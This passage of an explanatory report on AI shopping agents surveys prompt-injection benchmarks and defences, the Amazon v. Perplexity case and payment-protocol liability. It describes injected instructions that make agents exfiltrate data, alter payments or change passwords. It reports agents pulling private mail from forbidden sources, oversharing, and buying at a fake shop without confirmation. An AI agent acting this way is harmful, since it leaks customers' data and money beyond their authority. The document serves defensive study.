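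But these attacks are old and widely known, and model developers may have trained against them. *Trident* includes a new set of tasks in which the injected text often looks like part of the job, and 12.9% of those attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 without defences. Resistance to AgentDojo's attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can safely be trusted with payment authority.

### When one agent instructs another

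CaMeL's records can be lost when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on tool calls. The first asked the second for data on job applicants, then told the third to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

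The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the first agent included the summary in its message to the third, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent's planner read the attacker's instruction and added an email to the program. A shopping agent that hands an invoice summary to a separate payment agent could fail in the same way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted data through two separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks to 0.0%, from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 12.9% with no protection. The low figure for ordinary CaMeL suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks exploit its lack of separate channels, but an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it.

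### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to CaMeL is that a shopper often can't know the steps before seeing the shop. A checkout page may require the customer to log in first or enter a code from an email. These are instructions from an untrusted page, and the agent has to follow them to complete the purchase.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind, 20 of them about shopping. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3%. Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo hides this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. CaMeL's score of zero is a serious result, even though the test was harsh on it because the agents were told not to ask the user for confirmation.

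Such failures also have causes other than the fixed plan. On *Trident*'s new tasks, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the reader failed to extract what the program needed. A better policy, or a customer who could approve the harmless actions, might have let many of those 574 runs succeed.

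#### Planning anyway

Researchers have replied to the objection in several ways. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that most web tasks don't need a changing plan. To put the highest-rated headphones under $200 in a basket, for example, a program can search, discard results over $200, sort the rest by rating and add the first one, without a model reading the page.

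*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, an agent built on this principle. Before visiting a site, Baya writes a program using a documented list of everything the site can do. It completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop. Conventional agents completed 66.7% with the same list and 55.1% with only a browser. In a separate security test, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the conventional agents.

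This is good evidence that ordinary shopping can follow a fixed program, but someone has to write the list for each site by hand. Chow and colleagues did this for a handful of sites, and real shops change their pages without notice. Baya also averaged more than five minutes per task, compared with about one minute for the browser agent.

Baya isn't meant to stop a seller from influencing which product the agent picks. If fake reviews make a seller's headphones the highest rated, the program will buy them. CaMeL has the same limitation. If a merchant falsely claims that the cheaper shoes are discontinued, as in Louck and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's reader may return this claim as fact and the program may choose the more expensive pair. In a simple purchase, a payee list and a price limit already stop many of the thefts that CaMeL would stop. CaMeL adds more protection when the agent can also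 reach the customer's bank, email or passwords. In *The Same Zero*, for instance, all three attacks that got past the payee list changed a password.

#### Letting a page answer only fixed questions

*Trident* allows the plan to change but restricts what the planner can learn from a page. The planner may ask the reader questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice and which of three vendors sent it. The system measures each answer in bits:

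log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits

There are 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations of answers. The planner never sees the account number, since no short list of answers could contain it. A third model writes the security policy using only trusted information, before any model reads the email.

If β is the limit on bits from answers and σ the limit on bits from feedback, such as whether an action failed, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. A computer has checked the proof of this bound, but the bound is loose in practice. Typical runs used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, which together allow 2²⁴, or about 17 million, courses of action. The tests also set the limits too high to have any effect, so the results come from the policy, the customer's review and hiding the text.

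Those results are still much better than CaMeL's. Depending on the model, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of its new tasks under attack and asked for approval about once per task. Up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the customer approved everything, and none did if the customer rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. It did worst on the 18 tasks in which the email determines what to do, completing 22% to 41% of them. For example, when a customer says "take care of what the caterer asks for", the attacker's request looks like another request from the caterer.

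#### Delaying the decision

Kairos, which did well on the banking tasks, lets the agent read everything but controls what leaves the agent's computer. Ordinary code releases actions whose data come from trusted sources. It holds doubtful actions while the agent continues working, and a second language model later decides, with more evidence, whether to release them. This suits payments, which are easy to cancel while held but may be hard to reverse once completed.

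This performance depends on the second model. When Hempel and colleagues removed it and refused every doubtful action, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, close to CaMeL's level. But the second model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to fool it. In another benchmark, where the attacks adapt to the defence, 8.8% succeeded. The successful attacks were in tasks where the customer had told the agent to follow a document, which is similar to telling it to pay a bill as written.

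Another approach is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. *SecPO* (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B, which then completed 43 of Li and colleagues' 60 tasks, as many as before. In one task, the customer wanted to replace that day's running shoes if their rating was below 4.0. The model found a rating of 3.2 and bought a 4.4-rated pair for $80.49, within the $100 limit. Such training preserves the agent's usefulness but can't guarantee the model will resist future attacks.

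### Disclosing more than the task requires

An agent can also reveal personal data when nobody is attacking it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested whether web agents practise data minimisation, which means using sensitive information only when the task needs it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude all tended to use sensitive information unnecessarily. A prompt telling them to be careful reduced the leaks. The tests ran the agents on realistic websites, which Zharmagambetov found more informative than asking the models about privacy.

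Of the three newer agents in the *SPILLage* tests, only Comet overshared. According to *GapLeak* (2026), even a carefully instructed agent may disclose too much if it lacks information it needs to finish a task. It may look for that information in sources the customer told it not to use, and a manipulated website can then get it to disclose what it has collected.

Suppose a shopping agent can open the customer's mailbox but has instructions to use only the shopping list. A shop's form asks for a membership number that isn't on the list. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the number in a message from a clinic, and follows the site's advice to paste the whole message into a "verification" box. *GapLeak* found that least-privilege instructions only partly reduced such disclosures, and that agents given those instructions completed fewer tasks.

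CaMeL could block the last step, because a policy can forbid sending text from the mailbox to a shop. It would help less with leaks like Comet's, which came from the customer's own conversation. CaMeL's planner has to read the customer's request and could copy private details from it into a search. Placeholders work for a card number because the agent can shop without knowing it, but an agent looking for glucose test strips has to know what to search for.

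The mailbox is simpler to protect, because an agent without access to it can't disclose its contents, whatever fields the form contains. Removing access is more dependable than instructing the agent not to use it, though the customer may then have to type in the membership number.

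## Shopping agents inside the customer's own account: Amazon v. Perplexity

A browser agent works in the customer's own browser, where the customer may already be logged in to shops, email and a bank. An agent without a mailbox lacks this kind of access. Comet, the Perplexity browser whose agent overshared in the *SPILLage* tests, is a well-documented example because Amazon sued over it and the court papers describe how it works.

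### How Comet would buy the sneakers

McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a filing in support of Perplexity by a digital rights group and four other organisations, divide Comet into three parts. They are a browser on the customer's computer, an Assistant that works inside the browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The appeals court's opinion, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, adds that the Assistant works from screenshots. If a customer asks for the gold sneakers for less than $200, the purchase goes roughly like this:

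1. The customer has logged in to Amazon at some point. Amazon sent the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer, and the browser kept it.
2. The browser requests a page and sends the cookie with the request. Amazon recognises the customer and doesn't ask for the password.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instructions.
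4. The servers send back the next step, such as a click on a product.
5. The Assistant clicks, and the process repeats until it has placed the order with the address and card that Amazon has on file.

Perplexity says login details stay on the customer's device and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). That protects the password, but the agent can use the account without it while the browser holds a valid cookie.

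McSherry and colleagues also state that no part of Comet accesses the customer's past purchases or full card numbers unless they appear on a page that the customer has opened or told the Assistant to open. This limit is weak because the Assistant can open pages itself. If hidden text misled it into opening the order history, the screenshots could send that history to Perplexity.

The separations in the payment protocols don't apply to such a purchase:

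| | AP2 with the customer away | Comet in a logged-in account |
|---|---|---|
| The $200 limit | In a signed mandate that the credential provider checks | Only in the customer's request |
| Means of payment | A payment token | The card saved at the shop |
| Past orders and saved addresses | Not part of the protocol | A few clicks away |
| Does the shop know that an agent is buying? | Yes, from the mandate | Only if it detects the agent or the agent identifies itself |

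The issuer receives an ordinary charge from a shop the customer has used before. Neither the shop nor the issuer has a signed limit to check, and both may believe the customer placed the order personally.

### Amazon's complaint

The dispute began before Comet's release. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that in November 2024 a Perplexity tool called Buy with Pro was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, a label that a browser sends with each request. The label would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

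PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon says it complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf. The suit relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from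 it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Perplexity responded that an agent inherits its user's permissions (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). It later argued to the appeals court that building a browser, or automatically responding to users' prompts, is not intentionally accessing Amazon's servers (MLex, *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit*, 2026).

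### The March injunction

Amazon won a temporary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this reasoning, an agent needs Amazon's authorization as well as the customer's permission. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any website that prohibits agents from using its customers' accounts.

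The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal, but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to suspend it. The Ninth Circuit then paused the order before it took effect on 17 March (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

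Amazon had a good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures collected people's social media accounts in one place, with their permission, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held the company liable, comparing it to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and goes to the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission covers the box, but the visitor also needs the bank's permission to enter the building.

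At the Comet hearing on 11 June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested a similar comparison. According to the report carried by Stockopedia, he said it could be said that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has the intent that the CFAA requires.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central finding that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word does not cover a tool. The panel concluded that the person accessing Amazon was the customer, whose own computer requested the pages. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions,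 which did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers. That distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*.

The Californian law may define access more broadly, but it too applies to a person who causes unauthorised access, so that claim failed for the same reason. The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly, and worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent. It found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

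The ruling covers only what counts as access under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant on the evidence so far. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It also depends heavily on the browser running on the customer's computer. OpenAI's dots browse from the cloud, so the provider's machine contacts the shop, and *Power Ventures* looks considerably more relevant to an agent of that kind. The difference matters less for the customer's privacy, since Comet sends screenshots to its provider anyway.

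Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, and the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the lower court with no injunction in force.

### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The appeals court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Amazon then began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September, with a popup telling customers that using an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. If Amazon could prove that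 those servers contact its store directly, its hacking claim would be much stronger, because the ruling assumed that they don't.

A contract claim is also difficult because the terms cited in the popup bind Amazon's customers, and Amazon has little to gain from suing people who want to buy things from it. Buy with Pro may give Amazon a better argument, since Perplexity presumably had to accept the terms for any accounts it managed itself. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, who might now face the claims that Perplexity has escaped.

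Amazon can block an agent without a court's help if it can recognise the agent. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. By November, Amazon had blocked OpenAI's.

### Can a customer pass on their own access?

The best argument for Perplexity is that the agent does only what the customer is entitled to do. Customers may read their own order history and press "Buy now", and nobody expects them to get Amazon's approval for their browser or for a screen reader that presses the button for them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. If Amazon could veto such tools, it could exclude those that send customers to cheaper competitors, and it has its own agent to promote. McSherry and colleagues warn that a law against computer break-ins would become a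 veto over how the public uses websites.

Their argument is strongest for product pages, most of which anyone can read without logging in, and weaker for the password-protected accounts that the March injunction concerned.

Amazon's best argument is that the customer can't give permission on the shop's behalf. The account runs on Amazon's computers, and an agent in it can do things the customer never asked for. Unlike a screen reader, an agent can change its plans because of a sentence in a product review. In its petition for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). AP2's designers agree with part of this, since they class the customer's own agent as a potential attacker.

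Amazon's motives are mixed, though. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is a commercial objection.

The dispute combines two demands, that agents identify themselves and that shops be allowed to refuse them. The argument for identification is much stronger. A shop that knows an agent is buying can ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, or keep saved addresses off the page. But a company that expects its agents to be blocked once identified has a strong reason to disguise them, and the shop then can't treat them any differently from customers. A rule that required agents to identify themselves, and limited the grounds on which a shop could refuse them, would deal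 with both problems. The Ninth Circuit declined to create such a rule.

### Safeguards around payment

Whoever wins the legal argument, the customer still needs protection from a misled agent. The usual safeguard, asking for confirmation before a purchase, is harder to enforce in a logged-in account than in a payment protocol. With ACP, ordinary code can withhold the payment token until the customer clicks "Buy". Amazon already has the customer's card, so the browser's code has to identify which click places the order. Shops label that button in different ways, and a malicious page could label it "See delivery options". If the browser relies on the model to request confirmation, the model may fail to do so, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs.

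Some agents hand control to the customer at sensitive moments, as Operator did for passwords. Handing over control for card entry keeps the card number from the agent and lets the customer look at the page. This doesn't help at a shop with a saved card, because there is no number to enter.

A logged-out mode removes more of the agent's access. OpenAI's Atlas browser introduced one in October 2025 that lets the agent work without the customer's existing logins. The agent can compare sneakers, but it can't see the customer's order history, home address or saved card. McSherry and colleagues point out that Amazon's own privacy notice recommends signing out before browsing. Logged-out mode is the closest that browser agents come to least privilege, though it is less convenient because the customer has to log in and finish the purchase.

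Meta's Muse keeps credentials in secure storage so that the agent can use them without seeing them, much like the placeholders described earlier. Amazon objects that Muse appears to capture and store Amazon customers' credentials. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a password hidden from the model is still held in a system that Meta runs and Amazon can't inspect.

The security company Guardio tested Comet in August 2025 by building a fake Walmart site, directing the agent to it and asking it to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet treated the site as suspicious or asked the person to complete the checkout. In others it filled in the address and card saved in the browser and placed the order without asking. This inconsistency suggests that the model was choosing when to ask for confirmation or hand over the checkout. Logging out of the real Walmart site would not have helped, because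 the card came from the browser. A vault that releases the card only to listed shops would have stopped the purchase, because the fake site had a different web address.

Those results describe Comet in August 2025 and are weak evidence about current versions. Some newer products don't leave confirmation to the model. With ChatGPT Wallet, for example, the agent gets a substitute card number only after the customer has approved the purchase. A customer who overlooked the wrong web address could still pay a fake shop for one watch, but the thieves would not get the customer's real card number.

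## When one company acts for several parties

With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI runs both the agent that fills the basket and the screen on which the customer approves it. AP2 also allows this combination, and larger ones. In examples from AP2's documentation, the company behind the shopping agent may also provide the trusted surface and store the customer's cards, and a merchant may be its own payment processor or a credential provider. A company with several roles has the duties of each, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it keeps them separate.

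Outsourcing can also merge roles. AP2 lets a merchant have its payment processor verify checkout mandates. The processor then sees the order for the gold sneakers, which the separate mandates would otherwise hide from it, even though every message follows the specification.

### Separation by contract, by software and by key

What a separation is worth depends on who could break it:

| Separation | Example | Can a misled agent break it? | Can the company break it? |
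|---|---|---|---|
| By contract | A wallet's terms forbid combining payment records with shopping records | Yes, if it can reach both | Yes, but it would be in breach |
| By software | Ordinary code runs the approval screen, and the language model can't control it | Only through a flaw in the code | Yes, by changing the code |
| By key | Only the customer's phone has the key that signs approvals | Only by tricking the customer into signing | Only by tricking the customer into signing |

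Separate keys help only if different parties control them. If one company keeps the agent's key, the wallet's key and the approval key on its own servers, only its software enforces the separation. A key holder can also choose to undo the separation, as a SET gateway did if it sent the card number back to the merchant.

### Whose key stands for the customer

In AP2's user credential model, the customer's wallet signs the mandates. Merchants have to trust the issuer of the wallet's credential but not the company behind each agent, so one credential works with many agents.

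In the trusted agent provider model, the agent's company signs with its own key. The sneaker mandates follow this model, and their signing key is labelled "agent-provider-key-1".

Suppose the customer later denies having approved the sneakers. The merchant or bank can prove different things under the two models:

| Claim | The customer's wallet signed | The agent's company signed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the mandate since | Yes | Yes |
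| The customer's own key signed it | Yes | No |
| The customer saw the correct item | Only if the wallet displayed it correctly | Only if the company's screen appeared and displayed it correctly |

With a user credential, the bank can show that the key in this customer's wallet signed this order. To invent an approval, the agent's company would need access to that wallet. With the company's own signature, a genuine approval looks the same as one produced by a software fault that skipped the approval screen, or by an agent that got hold of the key. The merchant can prove only that the company vouched for the approval, and any further evidence the logs might contain would also have been written by the company.

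AP2's dispute rules don't account for this difference. Under these rules, mandates count as evidence of what the user saw once the signatures and hashes match. But if the agent's company signed the mandates, they are only evidence of what that company claims to have shown the user. This can still be good enough for a purchase like a pair of sneakers, because the company can't deny its own signature and has a reputation to lose.

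The two models can also overlap. AP2 allows the company that runs an agent to issue user credentials, so the signature comes from the customer's wallet but the agent's company vouches for it. Merchants therefore need to check who issued a credential as well as whether it is valid.

AP2 mentions a simpler future alternative, in which verifiers directly trust a passkey or another key in the customer's hardware. One company could then run the agent, the wallet and the approval screen without being able to approve a purchase by itself. The company could still show the customer one order and ask the phone to sign another, unless the phone itself displayed the order being signed.

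### The $199 purchase with one company in three roles

Suppose one company is the shopping agent, the credential provider and the trusted surface, and signs with its own key. The customer approves a $200 ceiling and leaves, and the agent buys the sneakers for $199. The company can now combine:

- the conversation, including the products the customer rejected and why
- the $200 ceiling and any other shops the customer allowed
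- the order, the shoe size and, in most cases, the delivery address
- the card details and the customer's other payments through this wallet
- the risk data that the approval screen collected
- the receipts for the order and the payment

Separate companies could match many of these records through the transaction ID, but they would have to agree to share them. A single company would only need to search its own databases. It could work out, for example, that this customer usually accepts prices close to the ceiling, which would be useful to a merchant.

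Some of the checks remain independent:

| Check | Who performs it | Independent of the agent's company? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer approved these limits | The agent's company | No |
| The payment is within the limits | The agent's company, and the card network if it receives the mandate | Only if the network checks |
| The order is the one the merchant signed, and the goods are permitted | Merchant | Yes |
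| The token belongs to this order | Payment processor | Yes |
| The card is valid and has enough funds or credit | Issuer | Yes |

The merchant would still notice a changed order, and the processor would notice a token attached to the wrong order. But if a fault in the company's software changed the customer's $200 ceiling to $2,000 before signing, the network would receive a valid mandate and approve a payment of $1,990, and the merchant and the processor would have no reason to object. The issuer could involve the customer without relying on the agent's company by asking for a one-time code on the issuer's own page. However, the customer would then have to be available to enter the code, and couldn't really leave the purchase to the agent.

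### The roles that Google and PayPal describe

Google's documents don't establish much about combined roles. The FAQ in AP2's documentation describes Google's agentic checkout feature, which buys things on a store's website at the customer's direction. Google is clearly the shopping agent there. Customers can also buy from merchants through UCP inside Gemini and AI Mode, Google's AI search. The documentation presents AP2 as a later extension for when customers delegate whole purchases, but doesn't specify which AP2 roles Google would take.

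*Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), PayPal's account written for the launch of AP2's first version, matches the protocol's roles to parts of the company. PayPal's wallet manages payment credentials and consent, and its checkout handles transaction details. Braintree (PayPal's payment processing service) and the company's core systems send payments to networks and issuers. PayPal could therefore act as both credential provider and payment processor in the same purchase, and its wallet could also obtain the customer's consent.

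These parts are systems within one company, separated by software, and Mehrotra adds that privacy and payment regulations reinforce the separation. The post doesn't make PayPal the shopping agent, so another company's agent could still choose the goods. But it proposes feeding information from the mandates into PayPal's fraud detection and using the mandates as evidence when PayPal settles disputes. PayPal would then judge disputes about approvals that its own wallet had collected, with better evidence than an outsider but also a reason not to find fault with the wallet.

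### Amazon's Buy for Me

Amazon already combines these roles on a large scale. Its Buy for Me feature buys products from other shops for Amazon's customers. Amazon began testing it in April 2025, and by November it had grown from 65,000 products to more than 500,000, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI Shopping Tool Faces Retailer Backlash Over Website Scraping*. In March 2026, Amazon put the number at tens of millions.

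A customer who finds another shop's product in Amazon's search results taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, shipping, tax and card on an Amazon checkout page. Amazon's agent then fills in the checkout on the other shop's website. Amazon says it encrypts the name, address and payment details it supplies. Encryption protects them in transit, but the shop's checkout has to be able to use them.

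Amazon is therefore the search engine, the shopping agent, the wallet and the approval screen. The other shop is the seller, and it handles delivery, returns and customer service. They see the following:

| | Amazon | The other shop |
|---|---|---|
| Items and price | Yes | Yes |
| Name and delivery address | Yes | Yes |
| Card | Yes, the customer saved it there | Its checkout receives the payment details |
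| Customer's email address | Yes, from the Amazon account | Apparently not, only an address at buyforme.amazon |
| The customer's searches on Amazon | Yes | No |
| Orders placed directly with the shop | No, according to Amazon | Yes |

The substitute email address protects the customer from marketing, but the shop can't easily recognise an existing customer or write to one without going through Amazon. With Buy with Prime, its checkout for other shops' websites, Amazon does give the shop the customer's email address and phone number, but only the last four digits of the payment method.

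#### What the merchants objected to

Some merchants discovered the feature through the unfamiliar email addresses. Angie Chua, who runs a stationery brand called Bobo Design Studio, complained that Amazon had enrolled her shop without asking and "turned us into drop shippers for them, against our will", according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). A drop shipper ships goods that another shop has sold. Chua received orders for out-of-stock or discontinued products, and one of her vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a picture of trousers.

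Amanda Stewart found about 4,000 products from her children's clothing shop, Mochi Kids, on Amazon. One of her suppliers forbids sales there, so she had to explain that she hadn't listed the products. The artist Sammy Gorin used Buy for Me to order a product from the password-protected wholesale section of her own website. Gorin worried that shoppers could see her wholesale prices and place orders without paying the sales tax they owed.

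Amazon replied that the programme was a test that helps customers find products and brings smaller businesses additional sales. It said it had received positive feedback and promptly removes any business that opts out by email. Chua counted more than 180 businesses that had contacted her with the same complaint, according to Bizcommunity's summary of CNBC's reporting. That is only about one in 2,200 of the 400,000 merchants whose products Amazon listed by March 2026, but merchants who had not noticed the listings could not have complained about them.

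The merchants' position resembles Amazon's own in its suit against Perplexity. Modern Retail reported that Amazon wants other companies' agents to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", yet its own agent bought from shops that had never agreed to take part. Amazon can partly answer this objection because its orders carry a recognisable email address, which lets shops identify and cancel them, as Stewart did. But she filled several orders before she realised where they came from. A shop that first learns of an agent from a paid order has to cancel the sale and refund the customer if it wants to refuse. Amazon could have avoided most of these complaints by asking shops for permission first.

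Amazon has since made it easier for merchants to take part by choice. In March 2026 it began accepting merchants' product feeds through other companies. In November it opened a free portal for US sales, where merchants verify their website and share their catalogue, according to *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026). Accurate feeds should reduce orders for discontinued products. But neither change requires Amazon to get a merchant's consent before listing the merchant's products.

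### Agents that pass work to other agents

Amazon's agent handles the whole purchase itself. A general assistant might instead pass the sneaker purchase to a specialist shopping agent run by another company. AP2 treats such delegation as possible, but version 0.2 leaves it out of scope.

An open mandate works only with the key of the agent it names, so the second agent can't use it directly. If the assistant keeps its key, the second agent can find the sneakers and return the order for the assistant's code to check and sign, without ever having authority to pay. If the assistant shares the key, the second agent can spend up to the full $200 limit, and nobody can tell the two agents' payments apart.

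The assistant could also sign a further mandate that names the second agent's key and sets a lower limit. AP2's rules for checking a chain of mandates already suit this arrangement, because the verifier must test the payment against the constraints in every open mandate. If the customer allows $200 and the assistant passes on $120:

ceiling = min($200, $120) = $120

If hidden text made the assistant pass on a limit of $500 instead, the limit would still be $200, because an agent can tighten the limit it inherits but can't loosen it.

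Total budgets are harder to enforce. If the customer allows $1,000 in total and the assistant gives two agents $600 each, each agent stays under $1,000 but together they can spend $1,200. A credential provider can prevent this by counting both agents' payments against the customer's original mandate, as long as all payments go through that provider.

The second agent also has to present the customer's mandate with its own, so it would learn about the $200 ceiling even if its own limit were $120. It also sees whatever instructions the assistant writes. It needs the product, the size and the delivery date, but a careless assistant could paste in the whole conversation. Ordinary code that passes on only a few fixed fields would prevent this.

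Several drafts published through the IETF, which develops internet standards, address delegation. One, from IETF (2026), notes that the common protocols for communication between agents carry messages but don't define limited authority. It proposes short-lived grants, signed statements that pass authority from one agent to another, and a deadline for cancellations to reach every company involved. Cancellation matters because a customer who revokes the assistant's authority may not know which other agents have received part of it.

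The Agent Identity Protocol, another IETF draft, adds rules for narrowing authority at each step. A third draft, from IETF (2026), would preserve the user's context for authorisation decisions and audit records. That would show whose limit applies, but it could also reveal to every company in the chain whom the agent is working for. These drafts are still proposals.

### One company or several

The case for concentration is partly about security. Suppose the agent's company and the wallet's company each have a 2% chance of a data breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent. The chance that at least one of them leaks something is:

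1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

If one company does both jobs with the same 2% risk, a breach is about half as likely as with two companies, but it can expose the conversation, the order and the card together. The chance that two separate companies both leak in the same year is only 0.02² = 0.04%.

Accountability is also simpler. A customer who receives the wrong sneakers has one company to contact, and that company can't blame another firm's wallet software, as the parties to Chase Manhattan's SET trial could.

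The main argument against concentration is that the company may have its own interests in the purchase. Amazon sells products that compete with those its agent buys elsewhere. Amanda Doerr, the Amazon vice president responsible for the programme, told Modern Retail (2026) that feeds provide "complete data directly from merchants" and that Amazon wants its shopping assistant to have all of it. Better data can improve recommendations, but it also lets a competitor see what other shops charge and have in stock. Similarly, when a company signs on the customer's behalf and its own agent makes a mistake, that company is the main source of evidence about what happened.

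A customer can have one company to complain to without that company holding every key and record. That company could take responsibility for the whole purchase while the approval key stays on the customer's phone and a different company stores the card. With ChatGPT Wallet, a separate payment processor already takes the card number.

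## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority

On 22 September 2026, six large banks published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks were Bank of America and Capital One (US), NatWest (Britain), ING (Netherlands), Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank (New Zealand). The paper describes customers as keen on shopping agents but worried about losing money: "They are not sure whether they will be protected" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026).

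The banks object to agents that ask customers for card details and type them into websites, and to agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The second practice could cost a customer more. If an agent pays in stablecoins to save a small fee, for instance, the customer loses the right to dispute a card charge. The banks also expect criminals to impersonate agents and merchants, and merchants to face many more chargebacks, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*.

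Banks plan to ask policymakers for mandatory disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, more transparency about how agents decide, and safeguards for customer data. They also want each purchase to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for and authorised, and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026)).

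Five days earlier, Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had already released products for managing agent risk and were developing a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with Ant International. Such tools help a bank recognise an agent, but the law and the card networks' rules determine who pays for its mistakes.

### Debit cards and bank transfers in the US

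Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and electronic transfers, protects customers against unauthorised transfers. The US consumer finance regulator (CFPB) defines these in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* as transfers "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The customer's loss is generally capped at $50 if they report the problem within two days of discovering it, and at $500 if they report it within 60 days. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised a transfer.

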